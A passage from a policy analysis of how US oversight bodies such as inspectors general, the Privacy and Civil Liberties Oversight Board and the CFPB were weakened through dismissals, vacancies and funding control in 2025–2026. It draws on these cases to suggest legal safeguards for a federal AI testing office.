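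Reyes put off the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter*. The two sides reported back to her on July 13, 2026, two weeks after that decision. On July 20 she set out the steps toward summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial, including a conference in late August. When she did so, 18 months after the dismissals, the inspectors had won neither their jobs back nor any money. If the violation deprived them only of the notice period, each is owed about a month's pay. If the dismissals had no legal effect until Trump gave proper notice, as the inspectors argue, the government could owe much more.

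### Nielson and Walker's theory of costly dismissals

Two years before the firings, Nielson and Walker argued that Congress can make officials fairly independent without for-cause protection by giving the president more to lose than to gain from dismissing them. They call this ability the anti-removal power, and it rests mainly on the Senate's right to reject a successor. Alexander Hamilton noted while defending the Constitution in the 1780s that a president who can't be sure of getting the desired replacement has a reason to keep the current official.

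They model this as a game in which policies are points on a line and the president and the official prefer different points. Replacing an official takes time and political capital, so the president will tolerate one whose preferred point falls within a certain zone around the president's own. If replacement took neither, the president would dismiss any official who differed even slightly, and policy would always end up at the president's point. An official inside the zone can safely follow their own views, while one outside it has to move policy to the zone's edge or lose the job. Congress can widen the zone by making dismissals harder or the successor's confirmation less certain.

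A president will tolerate more disagreement from an official when the Senate is less likely to confirm a like-minded successor. Suppose the president loses one point for each step between the official's policy and the president's ideal, and two points for dismissing the official. If the Senate is certain to confirm such a successor, the president will tolerate a gap of up to two steps. If the chance of confirmation falls to one half, and a rejection leaves the president no better off, the expected gain from dismissal halves, so the president will tolerate a gap of up to four steps. In general, the president dismisses the official when *p* × *d* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of confirmation, *d* the gap and *c* the points lost by dismissing the official.

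Some history supported the theory. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, is protected only by the president's duty to give the Senate reasons for a removal, and Nielson and Walker found no sign that a president had removed one in over 150 years. In the 1960s one comptroller openly fought a bill that the White House supported and kept the job. Nielson and Walker also pointed out that after Reagan's retreat, no president had tried to clear out the inspectors general again. They added that the duty to give reasons was not the only cause, and that their approach would sometimes fail.

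It failed in 2025, first because the Senate did little to penalize Trump for the dismissals. Two senior senators, the Republican Chuck Grassley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, asked him to explain them. But the Senate confirmed several of his replacements, including former aides to the officials they would oversee, whereas it had held up Reagan's replacements in 1981. The president's party had a majority both times, so party control alone can't explain the difference. The episode is consistent with the model, which predicts dismissals when *p* is high and *c* is low, but it shows that the protection can disappear without any change in the law.

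Dismissing many inspectors general at once also seems to have made each dismissal politically easier. The Obama White House had to write three letters to Congress about Walpin alone, while Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general and faced criticism for all of them at once.

A more basic problem is that the model was designed for officials who carry out policy. A president needs someone to run a banking regulator, so a rejected nominee is a loss, but a president who dislikes audits may be happy with an empty office. If a vacancy is worth nearly as much to the president as a friendly successor, the Senate's rejecting every nominee would hardly change the president's calculation. In the example, the president would again tolerate a gap of only about two steps.

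Even when the theory works, it may protect an official's job without protecting the official's independence. In the model, an official can keep the job by moving closer to the president's position. For a banking regulator that is an ordinary compromise, but for an inspector general or an AI tester it could mean softening a finding. The body would then survive and keep working, but it could no longer report what its leaders dislike.

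### Adding consequences to the rule

Congress could rewrite the act so that a president who ignores it faces an automatic consequence. Continued pay would be the easiest one to defend in court. The statute could keep a dismissed inspector general on the payroll until 30 days after Congress receives the required reasons. The eight plaintiffs would then have had a clear claim to their salaries, and the amount owed would have grown each month that Congress went without reasons. The government might object that Congress was fining the president for using a constitutional power. But ordinary salaries are probably too small for that objection to succeed, and claims for lost pay are a traditional way to challenge a dismissal, as in *Myers* and *Humphrey's Executor*. Because the salaries are small, though, a president would hardly notice the expense, and the January dismissals would probably have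 gone ahead.

Congress could do more by delaying the dismissal itself until 30 days after it receives the reasons, with the inspector general keeping full access to staff and files until then. Martin could have spent that month following up his office's warning about humanitarian aid. But this raises a more serious constitutional problem, because the president would have to keep an officer he had already decided to dismiss. Nielson and Walker leave even the existing notice period out of their recommendations, partly because of this constitutional doubt and partly because presidents had evaded the requirement by putting inspectors general on paid leave. *Slaughter* strengthens the objection. The best reply is that inspectors general mainly investigate and report, and the Court left some room for limits on dismissing officers who do that kind of work.

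Congress could also require judges to reinstate an inspector general without proof of irreparable harm, the ground on which Reyes refused reinstatement, and to rule within two weeks. This would have reversed the result in *Storch*, though perhaps only for a month. The government would reply that judges cannot restore a Senate-confirmed officer whom the president has removed. It took that position in *Grundmann v. Trump*, a case about a member of the Federal Labor Relations Authority, even though it conceded that the dismissal violated the authority's founding statute. The Supreme Court's decision in *Cook* weakens this argument because it confirmed that judges may keep an officer in post during a lawsuit. But Cook, unlike inspectors general, had valid protection against dismissal.

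Limits on who can replace an inspector general might have helped the offices' later work the most. For most Senate-confirmed posts, the deputy takes over automatically when the post falls vacant. The president may instead choose another Senate-confirmed official or someone who has worked in the agency for at least 90 days of the past year, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia has explained. In 2022 Congress narrowed the choice for acting inspectors general to people who already work in an inspector general's office. That may have helped at the Education Department, where one of Bruce's colleagues took over and continued to press the department until Trump removed her too.

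Permanent appointments have no similar limit. Congress could exclude anyone who has advised the agency's head in the past five years, which would have ruled out Mason, Fox and Walk. A rule that left thousands of experienced auditors and lawyers to choose from would probably survive a constitutional challenge. The Constitution lets the president choose whom to nominate, but Congress has long set qualifications for federal offices, and Chief Justice Taft accepted reasonable ones in *Myers*. The Senate could also have rejected these nominees without any new law.

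Nielson and Walker's proposals rely mostly on Congress's internal procedures, which courts rarely review. One proposal is a mandatory hearing at which the dismissed official could testify. Seventeen separate hearings would have restored some of the political backlash that Trump avoided by dismissing the inspectors general all at once. They also suggest that when a president fails to give the required reasons, ending debate on the successor should take three fifths of the Senate instead of a simple majority. Writing this into a statute could raise a constitutional question, because one Congress generally can't bind the next. If the Senate adopted it as a rule, a bare majority could abandon it, as majorities did with similar rules in 2013 and 2017. Blocking an inspector general's successor may also leave the post vacant, as a hostile president would want.

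The same kind of clause would be easier to defend for the director of the AI testing center, who would probably be an inferior officer under H.R. 9363. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) reports that the first judge to consider such officers after *Slaughter* upheld their protection against dismissal. A duty to give notice and reasons is milder than that protection, so it should be even easier to defend. If it had covered the center in April 2026, Commerce would have had to explain to Congress in writing why Collin Burns was leaving after four days. Burns would probably still have lost the job, but Congress would have had an official explanation to check against the competing accounts.

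## Vacancies, quorums and party balance

A president can silence a testing center by dismissing one director, but has to replace several people to take over a board. However, a board with too few members cannot make decisions. The rules for filling seats and for how many members a board needs to act have become much more important since *Slaughter* made dismissals easier at many agencies.

### Terms, holdovers and acting officials

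Members of independent boards usually serve staggered terms, which end in different years. These terms tend to outlast a presidency, so a board rarely turns over completely under one president, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Trump’s assault on independent agencies endangers us all*. But a president needs only a majority to control a board, and on a five-member board with six-year terms, an average of just over three terms end every four years. Most presidents could therefore choose a majority without dismissing anyone.

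Many statutes also limit how many members may belong to one party, while at other agencies party balance is only a custom. A holdover rule lets members stay after their terms end until a successor arrives, sometimes with a time limit. This makes it harder for a president to empty a board by nominating nobody, but it does not protect members from dismissal. It also lets a president keep a friendly member in place without a new Senate vote.

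The general law on acting officials does not cover members of the boards that run independent agencies, so vacant seats on those boards normally stay empty. At an agency with a single head, an acting official takes over and can make lasting changes before the Senate votes on a nominee. Bill Pulte served only briefly as acting Director of National Intelligence but oversaw repeated staff cuts, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump’s next intelligence director*. Russell Vought, acting chief of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, tried to dismiss 90 percent of its staff. A district judge blocked the plan, and appeals judges were still debating the order in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Shutdown Hearing Probes Courts’ Sway Over Trump-Era Firings* (2026).

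A vacancy therefore tends to give a president control of an agency with a single head, but tends to stop a board from working. Either outcome would suit a president who only wants AI testing to end.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews whether the US executive branch's counterterrorism programs, including the NSA's surveillance, respect privacy and civil liberties. It advises the president and Congress but does not regulate companies or decide cases, which makes it one of the closest American models for an AI body that only investigates and reports. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum.

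In January 2025 the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had one vacant seat, and three of its four members were Democrats. On January 21, the day after President Trump took office, the White House personnel office emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten to tell them to resign within two days or lose their posts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Trump had nominated both during his first term. The White House gave the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, the same choice, and Trump dismissed all three. That left only the Republican appointee Beth Williams, according to Just Security's *Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board Discusses What He Considers at Stake*. Because one seat was already vacant, two dismissals would have ended the quorum.

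Williams could still ask questions and speak for herself, but she could not adopt a report or recommendation in the board's name. The dismissals did not include staff, and the board had a written "Sub-Quorum Policy", which the government filed in court, presumably to show that some work could continue. Such a policy can keep existing projects moving, but it cannot replace the missing members' votes.

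LeBlanc and Felten alleged that the "sole purpose and sole result" of the dismissals would be to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed. The dismissals did leave the board without a quorum, but that purpose is harder to prove because Trump was dismissing Democrats from many boards at the time, including some that kept their quorums.

### LeBlanc and Felten's lawsuit

The board's statute does not mention dismissal, so the two members argued that its design implied protection. They pointed out that Congress had given members staggered, fixed terms and deleted a line saying they served at the president's "pleasure", according to MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025). The Justice Department replied that Congress had included no clear protection when it rewrote the statute in 2007.

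Judge Reggie Walton ruled for the fired members in May 2025 and ordered the board to treat them as though they had never left. He reasoned that at-will dismissal conflicted with the design of a nonpartisan, expert body (Nextgov/FCW, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025).

Six weeks later, three D.C. Circuit judges suspended Walton's order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). They wrote that Congress must use very clear language to limit dismissal, and that courts infer a limit only for bodies that decide cases. The members had warned that the board would lose its quorum. The judges answered that the Supreme Court had heard similar warnings in *Wilcox* and had still kept the dismissed officials out of office.

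The appeals court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. The lawsuit was still pending in mid-November 2026. On November 13, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to rule for the members. Four days later, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that a panel was considering dismissals at two little-known boards, very likely including this one.

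A victory in court could no longer restore the quorum by itself. Felten's term ended eight days after the White House email, and the holdover rule would have let him stay only until January 29, 2026. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but Franklin did not sue, and LeBlanc and Williams would make only two members.

The simplest lesson for drafters of an AI statute is to state the protection explicitly in the text, because the appeals judges were unwilling to infer it even for a body that only investigates and reports.

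### A similar board for national security AI

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, recommended the privacy board as a model for AI oversight nine months before the dismissals, in *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* (2024). The White House budget office had just set rules for federal agencies' use of AI but exempted national security systems, which range from domestic intelligence programs to autonomous weapons. The paper proposed that Congress either extend the privacy board's oversight to all of these systems or create a similar body for them.

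The overseer would review a system from the decision to deploy it through later changes, and could recommend that an agency stop using it. The overseer would have access to classified documents and to information about a model's training and testing. An official in each agency would have to tell the overseer about new systems, and the overseer would have to seek declassification of its reports.

The Brennan Center also wanted a much larger organization. In 2023 the privacy board had a budget of $12.3 million and 25 staff, only one of them identified as a technologist. Only one member had ever served a full six-year term, and the board had often lacked a quorum under earlier presidents. All members except the chair worked part-time. The proposal would make them all full-time, which might reduce resignations.

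Making members full-time would not have prevented the dismissals of January 2025. The proposal kept the six-year terms and the limit of three members from one party, but it did not limit dismissals or allow the board to issue reports without a quorum. An AI board on this plan would therefore have been about as easy to disable as the privacy board. Congress could add both provisions, but a president's claim to control is probably strongest in national security, so courts might be less willing to uphold for-cause protection there than at a civilian testing body.

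### Empty minority seats

On June 11, 2026, senior Senate Democrats wrote to Trump and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, to complain that the administration was leaving Democratic seats empty (Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, *Whitehouse, Reed Join Fellow Ranking Members Urging Trump & Thune*, 2026). They said Trump had dismissed more than a dozen Democratic members of independent agencies, including the National Transportation Safety Board, and had refused "in almost every instance" to discuss Democratic nominees. They also said many agencies no longer had any Democratic members. They asked Trump to reinstate the dismissed officials and fill the empty seats.

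Whether or not the White House replied, it did not change its nominations to the Postal Service's board. In late July that board had two Democrats, one Republican, one independent and five vacancies, according to Government Executive's *USPS nominations test the future of bipartisan boards*. Trump had nominated four Republicans and no Democrats.

All four Republican nominees could lawfully take their seats, because the law allows up to five members from one party and they would bring the Republican total to exactly five. The law also sets no order for considering nominees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Postal Service Board of Governors*. The Senate has traditionally moved postal nominees forward in bipartisan pairs, but the majority can abandon that custom. On July 21, Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the responsible committee, asked its Republican chairman to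 wait for Democratic nominees, but the chairman did not have to agree.

A party limit sets only a maximum. If no party may hold more than three seats on a five-member board, a president can fill three with allies and leave the other two empty. The three allies then make a quorum and win every vote.

A president who has won an election has a fair claim to a majority on the board. But three allies can outvote two opponents, so leaving the minority seats empty adds nothing to the president's voting power. It removes people who could see the same documents and disagree in public. For example, one member of the privacy board criticized the board for failing to seek declassification of its report on XKeyscore, an NSA surveillance program. On an AI board, a minority member might be the only person with both access to a troubling test result and a reason to talk about it.

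### Quorums and supermajorities after Slaughter

Congress could try to protect the minority through voting rules. After *Slaughter*, the Congressional Research Service listed two that do not restrict the dismissal of members. A quorum rule would stop a board from acting with too few members, so the Senate could keep the board inactive by refusing to confirm nominees. A supermajority rule would require more than a bare majority of votes, so on a board divided three to two, the president's party would need at least one vote from the other side. The Research Service warned that either rule could slow an agency or stop it from acting.

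The harm done by a high quorum or a four-vote rule depends heavily on the board's job. If a board licenses AI models and a president wants it to punish a disfavored developer, these rules could prevent the punishment. If the board's job is to publish test results showing that a model is dangerous, a hostile president wants it to do nothing, and the same rules make that easier to bring about.

In July 2026, a few months before the midterm elections, Trump emptied the leadership of the Election Assistance Commission, whose work includes certifying voting systems. *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that this raised doubts about certification and about whether the commission could approve major policies. Similar vacancies could stall a body that certifies AI models.

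The Senate's power to deny a quorum helps only when the Senate is willing to oppose the president, and it does not help against a president who wants the board inactive.

The effect of vacancies also depends on how a supermajority rule is worded. If Congress requires four votes, a board with three members cannot act. If it requires two thirds of the members in office, two of the president's allies on a three-member board can outvote the third member, so the rule no longer protects the minority. For a testing body, Congress could require the automatic release of completed results unless four of the five members vote to withhold them. A president could then not block a result by leaving seats empty.

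### A five-member board after two dismissals

Suppose an AI safety board has five members, decides by a majority of those present, and may have no more than three members from one party. The statute requires staff to publish completed test reports without a board vote. A new president inherits two allies and three opponents on the board and dismisses two of the opponents, leaving two allies and one opponent.

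| Quorum | What the three remaining members can do | Further departures needed to stop the board | Staff reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Act. The two allies can meet and decide without the opponent. | Two | Still come out |
| Three | Act only if all three attend. The allies win the vote, but any member can prevent it by staying away. | One | Still come out |
| Four | Nothing that needs a vote, until a new member arrives. | None. The board has already stopped. | Still come out |

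If the quorum is two, the president immediately gains a working majority. The president's two allies could close an investigation or endorse a developer's safety claims while the third member is away.

With a quorum of three, the remaining opponent could block a bad decision by refusing to attend. But an ally could block an unwelcome finding the same way, and the president could stop the board from acting at all by dismissing the opponent.

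A quorum of four prevents the allies from misusing the board, but it also stops the board from acting at all. The protection may be brief, because the party limit leaves room for one more ally. If the Senate confirms that person, the board will have four members and the president will control three of the votes.

The staff rule works under all three quorums, but it needs careful wording. With a quorum of two or three, the allies could order the staff to abandon a test before it produced a report, or replace the person in charge. The statute would have to forbid members from delaying completed reports and limit their power to cancel tests already under way. With a quorum of four, the members could not vote to interfere, but they could not approve new projects either, so reports would stop once the existing tests ended.

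There are reasonable objections to letting staff publish alone. Nobody elected them, they can make mistakes, and they might reveal something useful to attackers. Outside technical review and the removal of classified details, both on a short deadline, would deal with much of this. The reports would still carry less authority than a board's recommendation, but the privacy board lost its power to make recommendations when it lost its quorum.

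If Congress wanted one board both to test models and to penalize developers, it could require four votes for a penalty but have the board publish completed test results without a vote.

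## Who controls the money

An oversight board needs money to pay its staff, even when all its seats are filled. In autumn 2025 the administration closed an oversight body without repealing any law, by refusing to release money that Congress had already approved.

### From Congress to the agency

Congress usually starts with an authorization, a law that sets up a program and often names a sum for it but does not provide the money. H.R. 9363, for example, would authorize $20 million a year for the AI testing center, but a later Congress could provide half of that or nothing.

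An appropriation usually covers one fiscal year, which begins on October 1, and money the agency has not committed by the end of that year expires. Congress can also provide money for several years, or "no-year" money that stays available until the agency spends it. The president proposes a budget and can veto the final bill, but cannot change the figures in it.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then apportions the money, often in quarterly installments, to keep agencies from running out before the year ends. An agency that spends more than OMB has released breaks federal law, even if Congress approved more, so OMB can stop an agency's work by releasing nothing.

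The agency's head commits the money by hiring people and signing contracts. A head who wants the agency to do less can leave posts empty and contracts unsigned.

Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel money that Congress has appropriated must ask Congress, and may withhold the money for 45 days of its session while it decides. GAO, Congress's auditor, checks compliance. *Trump Administration's Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* (Dorgelo, Romig and colleagues, 2025) reports that GAO found several violations in 2025, and that OMB, the White House budget office, told agencies not to "feel compelled to cooperate at all with GAO". OMB also hid budget data that the law required it to disclose, until lawsuits forced it to stop. A president can defeat Congress through delay alone, because money appropriated for one year may expire before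 the dispute is settled.

### The inspectors general's council

Congress created the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency in 2008. The council trains auditors and investigators, sets standards for more than 70 inspectors general, and publishes their reports on Oversight.gov. Its Integrity Committee examines complaints against inspectors general.

Four days before the fiscal year began on October 1, 2025, OMB made what it called a "policy decision" to apportion no money to the council, according to *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026), which the ethics watchdog CREW and other nonprofits sent to Congress. The council had more than $27 million of no-year money (funds that do not expire) in its account, but it could not legally spend any of it without an apportionment. It therefore had to close on October 1, when much of the government closed because its appropriations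 had lapsed. The council sent staff home, suspended the Integrity Committee and switched off Oversight.gov, along with more than two dozen websites and complaint lines it ran for individual inspectors general.

Those inspectors general lost their websites even though OMB had not cut off their own budgets. An AI testing office that depended on another agency for its website or its computing power could lose them in the same way.

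An OMB spokesman told CBS News that inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan, and in some cases, have lied to the public" (CBS News' *Trump administration to defund federal watchdog council*). CREW says OMB offered no evidence for this. Mark Greenblatt, a former chair of the council, alleged that the real motive for defunding it was its earlier review of an inspector general appointed in Trump's first term. He probably meant the inspector general for Homeland Security. In 2024 a panel of fellow inspectors general found that this official had abused his authority, and he was one of the few Trump kept in 2025. This is circumstantial support at best, because the administration was reducing oversight in general and may have closed the council for that reason.

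Senior Republican senators Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Chuck Grassley objected at once in a September 29 letter to OMB, published by Sen. Grassley's office (2025). They pointed out that Congress had already voted the money, so any harm would be "solely due to OMB's decision". They asked what legal authority OMB was relying on, and why it could not review the council's work while the council stayed open. OMB later did review the council while it was open, so it had not needed to close it first. The review was still the best justification available to OMB, because a new government may reasonably ask whether an office wastes money.

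After 48 days OMB released nearly $4.3 million, which the council could use only for salaries, expenses and legally required payments. OMB has since released a fraction of the balance each quarter. By the end of January 2026 the council had committed $3.2 million, down from $8.8 million a year earlier. At its usual rate of spending on the days it was open, it would have committed about $5.4 million despite the closure, so the limits on the released money probably account for much of the remaining shortfall. By the end of May the council still had not committed $8.8 million.

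The senators' objections probably helped reopen the council, but they did not restore its freedom to plan. A body that has to go back to OMB every three months also has a reason to avoid offending it.

In July 2026 House members took up H.R. 9725, the *Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General Oversight Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would abolish the council and the Integrity Committee and transfer several of the council's functions to the director of OMB. James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, offered a rewritten version that would still abolish the council (Comer, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725*, 2026).

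There is a case for reform. GAO had recommended that the Integrity Committee work faster and keep better records, and the council's chair, Cheryl Mason, blamed some of its difficulties on a small staff and its legal structure. Congress is also entitled to abolish a body it created, and doing so by recorded vote is more accountable than withholding an apportionment. But POGO's *Opposition to the Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General Oversight Act* (2026), a letter from another watchdog group, identifies a conflict of interest in the bill. Under the bill, OMB would set oversight priorities and settle disputes over who may investigate what, even though an inspector general might investigate how OMB itself handles appropriations.

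### Proposed cuts for 2027

The administration has also used the ordinary budget process to ask Congress for less money for inspectors general. In *Weakening the watchdogs*, Piper compared the president's 2027 budget proposal with 2024 funding and found an average cut of 12 percent for the inspectors general of cabinet departments. The proposed cut was 28 percent at Justice and Interior and 21 percent at Commerce, the testing center's parent department. It was only 2 percent at Health and Human Services and 6 percent at Defense, where Trump had recently installed his own appointees.

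Piper notes that the five offices facing the steepest combined cuts to money and staff had all lost their leaders early in the administration and had no nominee to replace them. Piper thinks this pattern was deliberate. That may be right, but an office without a permanent leader is also worse at defending its budget, so the pattern could have arisen without a plan.

Congress had refused earlier requests of this kind, and average funding had not fallen since 2024. But staffing at the Treasury Department's office still fell by 30 percent in the administration's first year. The administration could cut staff without a vote in Congress, through layoffs, resignation offers and unfilled vacancies.

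Inspectors general have one budget protection that would be useful to an AI office. The president's budget must show both the amount each inspector general requested and the amount the president proposes, along with any warning from the inspector general that the difference would seriously hinder the office's work. The Transportation Department's inspector general used this right to object to a 13 percent cut. OMB can still propose a lower amount, but Congress will see the original request.

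### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress can also fund an agency without a yearly vote. When it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it let the bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve, which supports itself mainly with interest on the securities it owns. Each quarter the bureau's director requests the amount "reasonably necessary" for its work, up to a yearly cap, and the Federal Reserve transfers it. The statute also exempts the money from apportionment, so OMB cannot hold it back.

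Trade associations for payday lenders argued that this funding arrangement violated the Constitution, which allows money to leave the Treasury only under "Appropriations made by Law". The U.S. Supreme Court rejected their argument by seven votes to two in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd* (2024). Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation only has to be a law that identifies a source of public money and a purpose. It does not need an end date, and the First Congress had let the Customs Service and the Post Office pay their own costs from what they collected. The associations warned that this reading would let Congress free every civilian agency from any real financial check, but the majority answered that the clause requires nothing more. Congress could therefore probably fund an AI testing office in the same way.

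Standing funding does not protect an agency from Congress. In July 2025 Congress lowered the bureau's cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of what the Federal Reserve had spent on operations in 2009, adjusted for inflation. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calculated that the change reduced the 2025 cap from $823 million to $446 million. The bureau had requested $729.4 million the year before. An earlier proposal to set the cap at zero failed because the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on what a budget bill may contain, rejected it, according to Orrick's *Congress reduces CFPB's budget request cap following passage of reconciliation bill* (2025). Anyone who thinks elected leaders should control such agencies has little reason to object, since a majority in Congress lowered the cap openly and by law.

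The administration had already found a way around Congress. Russell Vought, the CFPB's acting director, also ran OMB. Credit Slips' *CFPB Funding Sophistry from the Office of Legal Counsel* (2025) recounts that in February 2025 he declined to request any money, saying the bureau had enough. The bureau operated on its reserve, which the Congressional Research Service put at $350 million in April. In October, Vought said on a podcast that the administration wanted to put the bureau "out" and would probably succeed within two or three months.

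*Whether the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau May Continue to Draw Funds* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2025) set out the legal argument for cutting off the money in November. The 2010 law funds the bureau from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". The Justice Department's lawyers read "earnings" as profits, meaning revenue minus interest costs. The Federal Reserve's costs had exceeded its revenue since 2022, so on this reading it had no earnings to transfer, and the bureau would have to ask Congress for an appropriation.

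Dictionaries define "earnings" as profit, and the 2010 law uses the word "revenues" elsewhere. But in 2024 the bureau itself had argued that "earnings" could mean money earned, and that Congress had written "net earnings" in another law when it wanted to subtract costs. The profit reading would also cut off the bureau's money whenever interest rates pushed the central bank into a loss, which is a strange way to fund an agency that Congress created after a financial crisis.

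Three federal judges have rejected the argument. On December 30, 2025, Amy Berman Jackson ruled that the bureau must keep requesting money, and observed that requests had gone smoothly even during the years of losses (Banking Dive). In March 2026 Edward Davila, a judge in California, ordered the bureau to continue its requests and set no end date (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds*, 2026). He doubted that the head of another agency had any authority to calculate the Federal Reserve's earnings. In September Ann Aiken, a judge in Oregon, ruled for a coalition of states, holding that "combined earnings" means gross revenue and that the director has a legal duty to request funds (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *State of New York v. Vought*). That duty now falls on Mark Paoletta, Vought's successor as acting director (Minnesota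 Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded*, 2026).

### Why the director's request is a weak point

The bureau's designers freed its funding from the yearly vote and OMB's control, but left it dependent on a request that only the director could make. They probably expected a director who wanted the money, but after *Seila Law* a president could install one who wanted the bureau to close.

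A court can order a director to request funding, but deciding how much the director should request is much harder. Davila's order covers "the amount determined by the Director to be reasonably necessary". A hostile director could obey by requesting only enough to keep a skeleton staff, and the challengers would have to prove that the bureau's legal duties cost more.

Vought did not do this in his first request after Jackson's ruling, which was for $145 million for January through March 2026. Three such quarters would total $435 million, close to the full 2025 cap. So the court order worked better than its wording suggests, at least at first.

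A statute could avoid the problem by ordering the Treasury to pay the oversight body without a request. An AI testing office, for example, might receive $20 million on the first day of each quarter. A fixed sum would also prevent arguments over the meaning of a word like "earnings". But the office would receive the money even if it no longer needed it, so the statute should let the director return whatever is unspent and let Congress change the sum.

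Both parties recognize how much depends on the bureau's funding. In June 2026, all 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee backed a bill to restore the money and lock it in (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). In September, two senior House Republicans proposed putting the bureau under yearly appropriations and curbing several of its powers (Heltman, 2026, *House Republicans debut CFPB reform package*).

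### Other ways to pay for an oversight body

A multi-year appropriation protects an agency from a hostile Congress for as long as the money lasts, unless Congress passes a new law to take the money back. It also lets a testing office sign longer contracts for computing power. But it doesn't protect against OMB, which closed the inspectors general's council while the council still had no-year money available. The agency is also vulnerable when the appropriation expires, because opponents then need only block a renewal.

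Agencies funded by industry fees often still depend on politicians for their money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, but Congress has to appropriate the money every year. If a statute lets an agency spend its fees directly, as the early Post Office did, only a new law or the companies themselves can cut off the money.

An AI office funded by fees would be vulnerable because it would depend on very few companies. If five developers each paid a fifth of the budget and testing was voluntary, any one of them could remove its share by withdrawing its models. Compulsory fees set by a formula would prevent this. Fees negotiated with industry give companies influence over the agency's priorities, as critics have long complained about drug companies' payments to the Food and Drug Administration. The same problem arises when developers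 pay private auditors.

If Congress endowed the office, it would vote once and the office would live on the returns. An office that spent 4 percent of its endowment a year would need $2 billion to cover an $80 million budget. That endowment would be 200 times the testing center's current yearly allocation of $10 million. Congress has funded the Truman scholarships this way on a much smaller scale, through a trust fund invested in government bonds. An endowment held in the Treasury would still need an exemption from apportionment. One held by outside trustees would be safer from OMB, but the trustees would gain power over the office, and any AI shares they bought would give the office a stake in the companies it tests.

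Private donors can provide money faster than Congress, but they can also withdraw it quickly, when a grant ends or sooner if its terms allow. A federal agency may accept gifts only if a statute permits it. The larger problem is credibility. Many of the most likely donors made their money in technology or own part of an AI company, so a hostile administration could dismiss an unwelcome finding as paid for by a developer's rival.

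### An $80 million office loses its appropriation

Suppose an AI testing office costs $80 million a year, or about $6.7 million a month. On October 1, Congress stops appropriating money for it but leaves the rest of the law unchanged. The office's spending stays the same, and OMB releases whatever money exists. The size of the reserve in the third row is based on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's reserve, which was $350 million in April 2025, or 48 percent of the bureau's last full-year request.

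| Arrangement | How long the office runs | What could end it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | It closes on October 1 | Nothing further is needed |
| Three-year appropriation of $240 million, voted a year ago | 24 months | OMB withholds the money, or Congress takes it back |
| Quarterly draw at the director's request, with a $38 million reserve | Indefinitely | The director stops asking. The reserve then lasts just under six months. |
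| Compulsory fees that the office can spend directly | Indefinitely | Congress repeals the fees, or developers win a court order against them |
| Endowment of $400 million earning 4 percent | About five and a half years | Congress takes it back, or the investments do badly |
| Three-year private grant, with two yearly payments left | 24 months | The donor withdraws |

These figures depend on OMB's cooperation. If OMB refused to apportion any money, the office would close at once under every arrangement that keeps its money in the Treasury without an exemption from apportionment. OMB could also treat the office as it treated the council. At the council's reduced rate, the office would have committed less than $10 million by the end of January, instead of the usual $27 million or so. It would stay open, but few people outside Washington would notice how little it was testing. For a drafter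 worried about the White House, an exemption from apportionment is therefore worth more than two extra years of money.

A reserve is most useful for keeping an agency open while a court decides. Davila ruled about three months after the groups sued in California, and Aiken took nine months in Oregon. Six months of money would have lasted through the first ruling but not the second, so nine months to a year is a more sensible target. The House apparently understood the value of a reserve when it drafted its version of the 2025 cuts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law, Provisions Related to CFPB Funding*, that version would have limited the bureau's unspent balance to 5 percent of a yearly cap that it also lowered. The limit came to $12 million, or about 18 days of spending. The final law left it out.

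A large reserve also lets a badly run office ignore Congress for most of a year, but this drawback is temporary because Congress can pass a law to take the money back. A reserve gives less protection against the office's own director. Vought tried to dismiss most of the bureau's staff while it still had money to pay them. If the director of an AI testing office succeeded in doing the same, the office would have plenty of money but nobody to run the tests.

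## Control over publication, information and staff

An oversight body with secure leaders and steady funding can still fail if other officials decide what it may publish, which records it may see and whom it may hire. The testing center had a director and a budget in June 2026, when White House officials told it to pause its public reports on models. No law prohibited that instruction, although Congress has protected at least one other office from such instructions since the 1970s.

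### The Energy Information Administration's publication clause

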